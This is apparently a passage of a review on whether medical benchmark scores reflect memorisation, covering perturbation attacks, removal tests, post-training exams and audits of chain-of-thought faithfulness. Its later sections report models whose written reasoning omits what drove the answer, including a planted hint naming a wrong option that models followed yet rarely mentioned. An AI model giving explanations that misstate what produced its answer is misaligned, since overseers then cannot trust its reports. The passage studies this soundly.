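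In one valid attempt, MedGemma 27B changed a man's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg in a question about his dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. This doubled the correct dose from 1,500 units (60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL) to the target of 3,000 units.

Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, and MedGemma produced 95 of them. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and its share of valid edits.

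| Model | Accuracy | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

The low rates do not show that models repeat memorised answers. Models kept their original answer in 57% of the invalid attempts, but they may have been right to do so. For example, GPT-4o mini had to alter a case of bowel inflammation so that a different biopsy finding became correct. It changed the patient from a man to a woman and then kept its original answer, which was sensible because the edit had not made the other finding correct.

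The target was also just the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small edit. Language models did all the judging, with no clinician, and an attempt could be valid even if the target was medically wrong. The test measures how well a model can write a case that changes its own answer. To detect memorisation, someone else has to write the edit and confirm the new answer.

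### Cases in which the familiar answer is wrong

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases built from a large set of simulated patients covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the story but replaces the findings that distinguish one disease from another, so that the diagnosis changes. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%.

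The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeats its diagnosis on the altered version. If a model diagnosed 80 original cases correctly and repeated the diagnosis for 20 of their altered versions, its rate would be 25%. This measure is more specific than a drop in accuracy because it excludes other mistakes.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested 17 systems and report that even leading models often fell into the trap. GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding altogether in over 35% of its errors. These stories were newly written from structured records, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. A model can therefore repeat an old answer because it relies on a typical pattern, and doing so on MedQA would not by itself prove that it had memorised the question.

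*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions that doctors wrote from scratch to exploit the same habit. In these questions, a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which normally raises the suspicion of a brain bleed, but was born without a brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed inside the skull possible. The better choice was to ask for more of the patient's history, and 53 of the 100 questions offer an option of this kind.

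The best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 48% to 52%. Five physicians averaged 66%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The physicians' result is also a modest standard, since most of them got 20 of the questions wrong. mARC-QA has no original version of each question, so it cannot measure a drop in accuracy or show that a model memorised anything. It does show that a model can give the usual answer even when the case rules it out.

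### Five rounds of searching for a failure

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (July 2026), Pan, Jian and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker, itself a language model, could make six kinds of change to the MedQA questions. A median of 94% of initially correct answers failed under these changes.

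| Change | What the attacker does | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Makes a NOTA substitution | The new option |
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which drug is *not* the best choice | All the other options |
| Choice expansion | Adds distractors until there are eight or nine options | Unchanged |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant detail, such as a relative's illness | Unchanged |
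| Cognitive bait | Adds three sentences in favour of a wrong option | Unchanged |
| Physiological impossibility | Inserts an impossible value, such as a temperature of 48 °C, and an option that reports false information | The new option |

For each model, the team selected 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. The attacker had up to five rounds per question. In each round, it reviewed the model's earlier answers, chose one or more changes, and applied them to the original question. If the model gave a wrong answer, the attacker stopped and the question counted as a failure.

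This test looks for the worst case, so a question counts as lost if the model answers any one of the versions tried incorrectly. If each round had an independent chance *q* of causing a mistake, the share of questions lost after five rounds would be 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵. A *q* of only 43% would produce a loss of 94%, and a *q* of 21% would produce the 69% loss of o4-mini, the most robust model. The real rounds were not independent, because the attacker used the results of earlier rounds, but the formula shows how much repeated attempts inflate the share lost.

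Measuring a drop in accuracy would require making the same changes to every question, including those the model first got wrong. In this test, the model had answered all 100 original questions correctly, so its score could not rise, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky. The result therefore does not imply that a model with 86% accuracy on MedQA would score about 5% on altered questions (0.86 × 0.06).

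Some of the failures also have little to do with memorisation or medicine. Before making any other change, Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one option could be correct. This instruction alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80% and cut the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35%. Each model had answered the 100 questions correctly under the usual instruction, so the new instruction must account for some of the later failures.

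Question inversion was the most effective single change, with an average failure rate of 60%. But it turns a question with one correct answer into one with several, and a model got no credit unless it listed them all, so it could know the best drug and still fail. Pan and colleagues also treat answer negation as effectively always valid, whereas the clinician in Bedi and colleagues' study rejected 32 of 100 such substitutions.

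The results for misleading sentences are unclear. Pan and colleagues call these sentences highly effective on MedQA in their results section, but in their discussion they call them ineffective and suggest that models have learned to ignore them in familiar exam questions.

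## Testing whether the questions were memorised

A drop in accuracy after a perturbation is only indirect evidence of memorisation. Researchers can test for it more directly by hiding part of a question and checking whether the model still answers correctly, by asking the model to write the hidden part, or by using questions that cannot have been in its training data.

| Test | Result that would suggest memorisation | What else could produce that result |
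|---|---|---|
| Hide the options | The model gives the listed answer in the same words | It worked out the answer from the case |
| Hide the case or its image | The model still does better than guessing | The options or the remaining text contain cues |
| Show only the options and ask for the question | The rebuilt question has details that the options don't imply | Very little, apart from a lucky guess |
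| Compare exams from before and after training | The model scores higher on the older exam | The older exam was easier |
| Ask about an invented organ | None, since there is nothing to remember | A high score comes from exam technique |

### Hiding the options

In September 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 models on 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google) and added two open-weight models as a check. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus were the strongest models tested. They did not test any Claude or Gemini models.

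Each model answered the questions with the options and then again without them, in its own words. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the free answer matched the answer key. The averages below cover the 12 paired models and leave out PubMedQA, because hiding its options ("yes", "no" and "maybe") changes nothing.

| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
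| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |
| All 2,576 questions | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Every model lost between 24 and 40 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options, by ruling some out or recognising the right one.

The drop in accuracy when the options are removed does not measure memorisation. If anything, it is evidence against the simplest form, in which a model has memorised each case together with the wording of its answer. Removing the options would not lower that model's accuracy, although it would leave a model that remembered only the answer letters unable to answer any question correctly.

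Several other things contribute to the 31-point drop. Without options, models lose their lucky guesses. Under the guessing formula used earlier for MedBullets, a score of 82.3% with four options means that the models knew 76.4% of the answers, so removing the options should lower the score by about 6 points. Some stems also cannot be answered without the options, which may be why the drop was largest on MedMCQA, where the stems are shortest. Grading contributes too, even though the judge seems to apply the key accurately (an outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts and called the other borderline). A question about the next step in treatment may have several acceptable answers, but only the one in the key earns a point.

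Some models also reasoned much less without the options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and 530 without them, including the prompt, apparently because it ran in its reasoning mode only for the multiple-choice test. Without the options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question, which leaves almost none for reasoning after subtracting the prompt, and MedGemma 4B used about 210. These three models had the largest drops, at 36.8, 37.6 and 40.0 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models more dependent on the options, but shorter reasoning would explain the MedGemma results equally well.

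The test's set-up probably affects the scores a great deal. Llama-3.3-70B scored 83.1% both with and without the answer options in Cocchieri and colleagues' test, whereas its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, fell from 89.9% to 60.8% without them in this one, on nearly the same questions. Weaker medical knowledge in the newer model is unlikely to explain that difference.

### Hiding the image

Another test removes the evidence instead of the options, to see whether a model can answer when it should not be able to. Gu, Fu and colleagues did this with medical images in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025; a version was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). They used 1,141 questions from the journal JAMA and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with a written case and an image. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that they judged to require the image. Random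 guessing on these would score 20%.

| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | 175 image-dependent questions, with image | The same 175, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
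| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

The small losses on JAMA when the images are removed do not suggest memorisation, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study found that most JAMA questions can be solved from the text alone.

The 175 image-dependent questions are more informative. Four of the five models scored 34% to 38% without the image, well above chance. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to choose, which was the best response when the key evidence was missing.

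A model could score above the 20% expected from guessing without remembering any of these questions. The patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses likelier than others, even when the image is needed to decide between them, and the options may contain cues. Another test by Gu and colleagues helps to distinguish memorisation from these explanations. They replaced one, two, three or all four distractors with plausible alternatives and left the correct option in place. A model that remembered the correct answer would still have chosen it. But with the image hidden and all four distractors replaced, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, and the other three models that had beaten chance scored 17% to 20%.

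When the models could see the image, the same replacements raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The new distractors were therefore easy to rule out from the image, though not from the text. The models had apparently been using the original distractors as clues to the answer. Exam writers tend to build distractors around the correct answer, which can then stand out as the option that has the most in common with the others.

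Without the image, shuffling the options lowered the scores of three of the models by 4 to 6 points but did not lower o4-mini's. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models rely on the position or format of the options. The drops amount to 7 to 11 questions, so chance could account for much of them.

In a further test, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that supported a distractor, the visual counterpart of an answer-changing edit. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues suspect that the stronger models relied on learned associations between images and answers. They may be right, but a new image can also be harder to read. As with edits to the text, measuring how often a model repeats the original answer would help to distinguish these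 explanations.

### Hiding the patient case

Afrasyab adapted the test to text. A program deleted the patient case from each question and kept the final query and the options. It then added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question", which became the correct choice. The prompt included the same hint as in the answer-removal test. The table shows how often each model chose a medical answer anyway.

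| Model | 300 MedQA questions | 200 MedMCQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.7% | 89.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.7% | 85.5% |

The alarming results in the MedMCQA column come from a fault in the test, as Afrasyab points out. Most MedMCQA questions have no patient case to delete. The question about the second primary molar is just as answerable after the deletion as before, so a model is right to answer it, but the test counts the answer as a mistake. In any removal test, somebody has to check that the removed part was needed to answer the question.

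The same fault may affect a few MedQA questions whose last sentence can stand alone, which would make the MedQA rates slightly too high. But the rates were repeatable. Each model's rate had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 percentage points when Afrasyab ran 50 of the questions five times.

The MedQA rates are limited evidence about memorisation because they count every medical answer, whether or not it matches the original key. Cocchieri and colleagues did count correct answers when they hid the stems, and their models scored above chance, but the models had no way to abstain. Both results fit models that can often guess an answer from the options but will usually respond that the case is missing if the format allows it.

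### Rebuilding the question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The prompt named the type of exam but not the topic. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the model's question asked for the same thing as the original. The idea is that a model should be better at rebuilding a question it has seen before.

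The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest rebuilt 9%. Each model's ordinary multiple-choice accuracy on the questions it could rebuild was then compared with its accuracy on the rest. The last column of the table shows how many points the model would lose if its advantage on the rebuilt questions disappeared, calculated by multiplying the share rebuilt by the difference between the two accuracies.

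| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy on rebuilt questions | Accuracy on the others | Contribution to the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 0.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 1.2 |

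The 12 models averaged 88.4% accuracy on the questions they rebuilt and 81.0% on the others, a difference of 7.4 points. Without the answer options, the averages were 62.9% and 48.4%, a difference of 14.5 points. Most correct answers were to questions the model could not rebuild. Depending on the model, it correctly answered 56% to 71% of all questions without being able to rebuild them, and both rebuilt and correctly answered 7% to 25%.

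Familiarity with the questions appears to add one or two points to a score. That estimate could be too high or too low, because a model might rebuild a question it has never seen or fail to rebuild one it has.

### Recall or inference

The cystic fibrosis question shows how a model could reconstruct an item it had never seen. Anyone who knows the vitamins can tell from the options that the question is about a vitamin deficiency, and that slow clotting points to vitamin K. But nobody could infer that the patient is 27 or that her brother is infertile, so a model that supplied those details would almost certainly have memorised them.

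Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for distinctive details in 120 of the rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and that 10 did not really match the original. Neither run found a question that reproduced a distinctive detail. The check is limited because the prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented patient details, so a model may have left out details it remembered, such as the 27-year-old patient.

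In a second check, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to continue it word for word. One version of the prompt named the benchmark, which should help a model that has memorised the text, and the other described the text only as an exam question. Naming the benchmark made almost no difference to textual overlap, which averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it on a scale from 0 to 100. Near-verbatim continuations were rare, at 10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it.

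The rebuilding rates also look more like inference than recall. Models with higher medical scores tended to rebuild more questions (a correlation of 0.87), as one would expect if rebuilding a question mainly required medical knowledge. Contamination could produce the same correlation, but the larger models did not gain their lead on familiar questions. On questions that only the larger model of a pair answered correctly, its rebuilding rate was on average 6.5 percentage points lower than usual.

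The 7.4-point difference comes from comparing different questions, and easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to rebuild. The strongest evidence is therefore in the supplement, where Nananukul and Kejriwal compare the models with each other on the same question. If familiarity helped, the models that could rebuild a question should have answered it correctly more often than the models that could not. Their odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times as high, a difference well within chance (p = 0.43). The advantage on rebuilt questions seems to come from the questions, not from a model's memory of them.

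This also weakens the finding that the advantage doubles without the options. It doubles in percentage points because scores with the options are already close to the ceiling, but the odds ratio between rebuilt questions and the others is about 1.8 either way. With the options, the odds of a correct answer are 7.6 to 1 on rebuilt questions (88.4/11.6) and 4.3 to 1 on the others (81.0/19.0).

These two checks make word-for-word memorisation an unlikely explanation for the 12 models' scores, but they do not rule out contamination through looser kinds of memory. A model may recognise a question that it cannot recite, or may have learned which answer goes with a certain kind of case without storing either text. For example, both checks would miss a model that had memorised "slow clotting" as the answer to the woman with bronchitis, but wrote a plain question about vitamin K when given only the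 options and continued with a different family history when given half the stem.

### Exams written after training

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. New licensing exams provide such questions every year, with official answers. Sánchez Salido and colleagues instead used a private exam, which gave a similar guarantee.

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, tested four models on the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025. They ran the tests in August 2025 through the ordinary chat interfaces, with reasoning modes on and web search off. The table shows the scores and each model's training cut-off, the date its training data end.

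| Model | Training cut-off | 2019 exam (393 questions) | 2025 exam (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 379 (96.4%) | 385 (96.3%) |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | 374 (95.2%) | 384 (96.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 385 (98.0%) | 386 (96.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 377 (95.9%) | 385 (96.3%) |

None of the models scored significantly higher on the 2019 exam than on the 2025 exam, and two scored slightly lower. The 2025 exam had a larger share of questions that students found easy (60% against 51%), which could have hidden an advantage on the 2019 questions. But reweighting the 2019 results to the 2025 mix of difficulty changes each score by less than half a point.

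Liu and colleagues state that no model had prior access to the 2025 questions, because the health ministry published them on 28 April 2025. The dates support this for GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is less certain for Claude Opus 4.1, because candidates sat the exam in February and the model's training cut-off is in March. Preparatory schools discuss the questions as soon as the exam is over, so some could have reached its training data. Grok-4's interface had no switch for web search, so Liu and colleagues could only instruct it not to search, and the official answers were already online when they tested it.

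The models' high scores on the new exam limit what the comparison can show about the 2019 one. If a model can solve 96% of the questions without relying on memory, even perfect recall of the 2019 exam would raise its score by only about 4 points, and the margin of error on each difference is nearly 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no test for memorisation, and they treat the 2019 results as supplementary. The 2025 results are more informative because they show that at least three of these models could score about 96% on a national medical exam without having seen its questions.

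In a second case, from Spain, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) used the January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, with 839 valid questions in total. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with two prompts, making 12 configurations. OpenAI and Anthropic had released all the models by December 2025, so the questions cannot have been in their training data. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly, and all 12 agreed on the right answer to about 81%.

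García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón also measured how often the correct answer could be picked from wording alone. A classifier that saw only surface features of each question and its options scored 34.4%, and always choosing the longest option scored 34.6%. Both beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the exams contain shortcuts, but these are far too weak to explain a score of 94.8%. The models were also not clearly more accurate on the questions that the classifier got right. A language model may still notice subtler cues than a simple classifier can.

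These scores are about as high as the best ones on MedQA. If leading models' MedQA scores depended on recalling particular questions, we would expect those models to do noticeably worse on new exams. The comparison is loose because the exams differ in difficulty, language and subject, and it doesn't cover smaller or older models. A new exam also doesn't rule out the milder kind of familiarity that Nwadike and colleagues describe, since licensing exams cover the same diseases in the same style every year.

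### An exam about an organ that does not exist

Even a new exam tests real medicine, which is covered at length in models' training data. To measure how well models can score on exam technique alone, researchers have to invent the medicine. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) made up an organ called the Glianorex. They had language models write textbooks about it, in English and French, and multiple-choice questions based on the textbooks. They then gave other models and physicians the questions without the textbooks.

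The models averaged 64%, while the physicians averaged 27%, about what guessing gives with four options. The models had no facts to recall and no earlier exam to remember, so their extra points must have come from the questions themselves. An option might fit the stem's vocabulary better than the others, or sound more like the kind of sentence that is usually correct.

The 64% figure does not carry over to MedQA. Language models wrote the fictional questions, and a model may easily spot which option another model wrote as the correct one. People write licensing exams, usually with some training in how to avoid such cues, and these cues helped the Spanish classifier far less there. The physicians' score also indicates that human test-takers don't use these cues. An editor who reads altered questions and sees nothing that gives the answer away may therefore be missing cues that a model can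 pick up.

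## Checking whether the written reasoning supports the answer

The chain of thought a model writes before answering helps explain its choice only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its answer. A model can instead settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it.

Liévin and colleagues' review of InstructGPT showed that a correct answer can follow a partly wrong argument. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse, a case in which Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly but answered wrongly. A reader can spot a bad argument in the written reasoning but can't tell whether the model depended on it. Testing that requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

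### Editing a step and asking again

The method goes back to 2023 experiments on Claude models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers cut the models' chains of reasoning short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. For example, a model's chain for the cystic fibrosis question might go from the mutation to a lack of vitamin K to slow clotting. The researcher would change "vitamin K" to "biotin", delete the last step, and give the question and the edited chain back to the model.

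If the answer depends on the written reasoning, the model should now choose the option about raw eggs. If it still chooses slow clotting, either the answer came from somewhere else or the model corrected the mistake. Cutting the reasoning after the first step tests whether the model had already reached its answer by then. Paraphrasing the reasoning serves as a control, since it should not change the answer.

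The result also depends on whether the model may keep writing, because a model that keeps writing can solve the question again from the intact stem. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by deleting the whole chain, then either letting the model continue freely or forcing an immediate answer by adding the words "Thus, the answer is". The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

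| Model | Own chain, forced answer | No chain, free to continue | No chain, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8% | 67.2% | 47.0% |

Without its chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 32 points when it had to answer immediately, but only 11 when it could continue writing first. Letting it continue therefore hid about two-thirds of its dependence on the chain. Shuffling the lines of the chain lowered the three models' scores by at most 2.5 points on these questions, so a model can evidently depend on the content of its chain but very little on the order.

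### Fourteen models and thirty edits

In August 2026 Xu and colleagues published an audit of models' written reasoning on 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of them trained for medicine. They also tested two small open-weight models tuned for reasoning and three closed models.

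Seventeen of the 30 edits changed the chain, and the model then continued from the edited version. These edits cut the chain to 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant note, swapped neighbouring steps, paraphrased words or reversed an "X and Y" phrase. The other 13 edits changed the question. The table gives results for 11 of the 14 models. The accuracy drop is the average over five kinds of chain edit, and the last column covers edits to the question.

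| Model | Type | Original accuracy | Accuracy drop after chain edits (points) | Question edit neither mentioned nor followed by a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open, general | 51% | 0.7 | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open, general | 67% | 0.7 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Open, general | 68% | 1.2 | 72.1% |
| Med42-8B | Open, medical | 66% | −0.6 | 68.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Open, medical | 50% | 4.1 | 88.9% |
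| Meditron-7B | Open, medical | 24% | 3.2 | 25.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Open, reasoning | 55% | −1.2 | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-D | Open, reasoning | 60% | −0.5 | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 77% | −0.3 | Not measured |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 85% | 0.3 | Not measured |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 82% | −0.6 | Not measured |

The median accuracy drop was about zero. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning chains largely "decorative", meaning that they do not cause the final answer. This is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which would also require the chain to misdescribe what did cause the answer.

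The chain edits don't fully support even the weaker charge, because most of them were mild. The number edit changed a figure by at most 7, so a 27-year-old patient might become 29. No edit added a false medical claim or an argument for another option, so the audit doesn't measure how often an answer follows a chain that supports a different option. The GPQA results suggest that swapping two steps would have little effect even on a model that needs its chain. The models could also continue reasoning after an edit, which let them repair the damage or start again.

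Truncation is the harshest of the edits, and in nine of the eleven open models it left 64% to 93% of answers unchanged. But an answer counted as unchanged if the model still gave it with any one of the three shortened chains, including the one that kept three-quarters of the steps, where the text may already have named the diagnosis. *MamaReason* (2026) distinguishes the answer a model gives when cut off from the diagnosis its text has already stated.

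### Question edits that the chain ignores

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning reflected changes to the question. They used 10,615 edits that altered the patient's age or sex, negated a finding or reversed a word such as "mild". One edit changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug as before.

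| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The audit's headline figure, 72.9%, can count sound reasoning as a failure, because a chain need not mention a patient's age if it makes no difference to the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the question edits and found that 98.5% left the original answer defensible or at worst ambiguous, so a model that kept its answer was usually right and is faulted only for not mentioning the edit. A second count, in which a language model judged whether the chain used the edit, gave 74.3% and has the same problem. The 16.6% is stronger evidence that the written reasoning does not support the answer, because in those cases the edit changed the model's answer and the chain did not mention it.

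The third test compared answers with and without a chain of thought. Across the nine ordinary open models, the median score was 0.4 points lower with a chain of thought, and Sadanandan and Behzadan report a loss of 5.7 points for MedGemma-4B. These losses probably reflect the limits of small models more than a general effect of written reasoning, since Grok 4 Fast scored 17 points higher on MedQA with its reasoning mode on.

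For the three closed models, Xu and colleagues saved only the answer letters and ran no comparison without a chain. Only the chain-edit test therefore covers all 14 models. On that test, the closed models behaved like most of the open ones, with accuracy changing by 0.6 points at most. Whether their chains mention edits to the question is unknown. (The audit's option-shuffling check on GPT-4o-mini, with its doubtful scores, doesn't help.)

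### Tests on stronger closed models

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote a phrase from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time in the question and asked the model again. Blacking out a phrase changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

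*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes this test as removing reasoning steps, but the test did not edit any reasoning chains. It shows that a single cited finding is rarely essential to the answer. Patient cases written for exams usually include several findings that support the same answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, which they take as a sign of unfaithful explanations. Yet accuracy fell slightly for all three models. These results are compatible only because the "rescue" rate covers just the questions a model first got wrong. The published figures for GPT-5 imply that deletions corrected about 33% of answers on the eight questions it first got wrong and made about 5% of answers wrong on the other 92, so they lowered its accuracy overall.

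The researchers' test with hints is better evidence because they knew what had changed the answer. They added a sentence to the prompt naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. The explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the models' written reasoning. On MedQA, this changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini and 48% for Grok 4 in reasoning mode. These figures may be unreliable, because the study reports 42% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedQA, while Afolabi and colleagues measured 89%.

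A low rate may also mean that the chain contains more than one sufficient argument. If the chloride transporter mutation and the infertile brother are each enough to conclude cystic fibrosis, removing either sentence leaves the other, and the answer never changes. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation, arguing that very low rates would require an implausible number of separate arguments, up to 1,000 in one case, but this example needs only two.

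### Reading the reasoning behind wrong answers

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, took the older approach of reading the text. They ran OpenAI's o1-preview on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in January 2025 and looked up each of the 63 missed questions on its source website.

Twenty-six of the 63 questions (41%) were faulty. Fourteen had lost a figure needed for the answer, and 12 were ambiguous in ways that the source had since corrected. One of the ambiguous questions describes an infant with a heart murmur. The current version adds muscle spasms during a blood pressure reading, which point to a chromosomal deletion instead of alcohol exposure in the womb. The team later gave the 26 questions to GPT-5.2 Pro, which flagged six as faulty, whereas o1 and o3-mini had flagged none.

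Leaving out the 26 questions would raise o1's score from 95.1% to 97.0%. That correction is one-sided, because nobody checked the 1,210 questions that o1 got right. Some of those have presumably lost their figures too. If o1 correctly answered a question that can't be answered as printed, that answer would be worth examining for memorisation or shortcuts.

Two authors then classified the reasoning behind the 37 remaining errors. In 11, the reasoning gave too much weight to a minor detail and neglected a decisive one. Another 11 errors concerned treatment, nine concerned diagnosis, and six concerned ethics or statistics. Three other models answered 38% to 49% of the same 37 questions correctly. Written reasoning can also reveal a shortcut. In one question about a patient who lacks a type of antibody, o3-mini wrote that it was choosing option D because no other option mentioned antibodies.

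But the classification describes only the written reasoning. Nobody edited the faulty steps to test whether they caused the wrong answers. Liu, Liu and Wright acknowledge that starting from wrong answers also misses "silent failures", in which bad reasoning happens to end in the correct option.

### Features inside a model

The same study also examined a model's internal representations. A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, most of which help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite this list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

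Liu, Liu and Wright trained one on a middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model. They picked out the features most active around words typical of reasoning, then strengthened them while the model answered questions.

| Benchmark | Unchanged model | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| MedMCQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
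| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |

The gains on MedQA and PubMedQA were statistically significant, but they do not show that the features carry out medical reasoning, because the team did not strengthen random features for comparison. The model also wrote more, about 73% more on MedQA at strength 4. Liu, Liu and Wright argue that the extra length did not cause the gains, since longer chains were no more accurate within each setting. But harder questions tend to get longer chains, which could hide a benefit from length.

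The labels on the features are doubtful as well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few words associated with supposed reasoning features into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active, depending on the model and data. Such a feature may therefore respond to a word like "wait" rather than to reasoning. Ma and colleagues chose their features by a different method, but a method that starts from typical reasoning words seems at least as likely to produce wrong labels.

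### Unfaithful text and memorised answers

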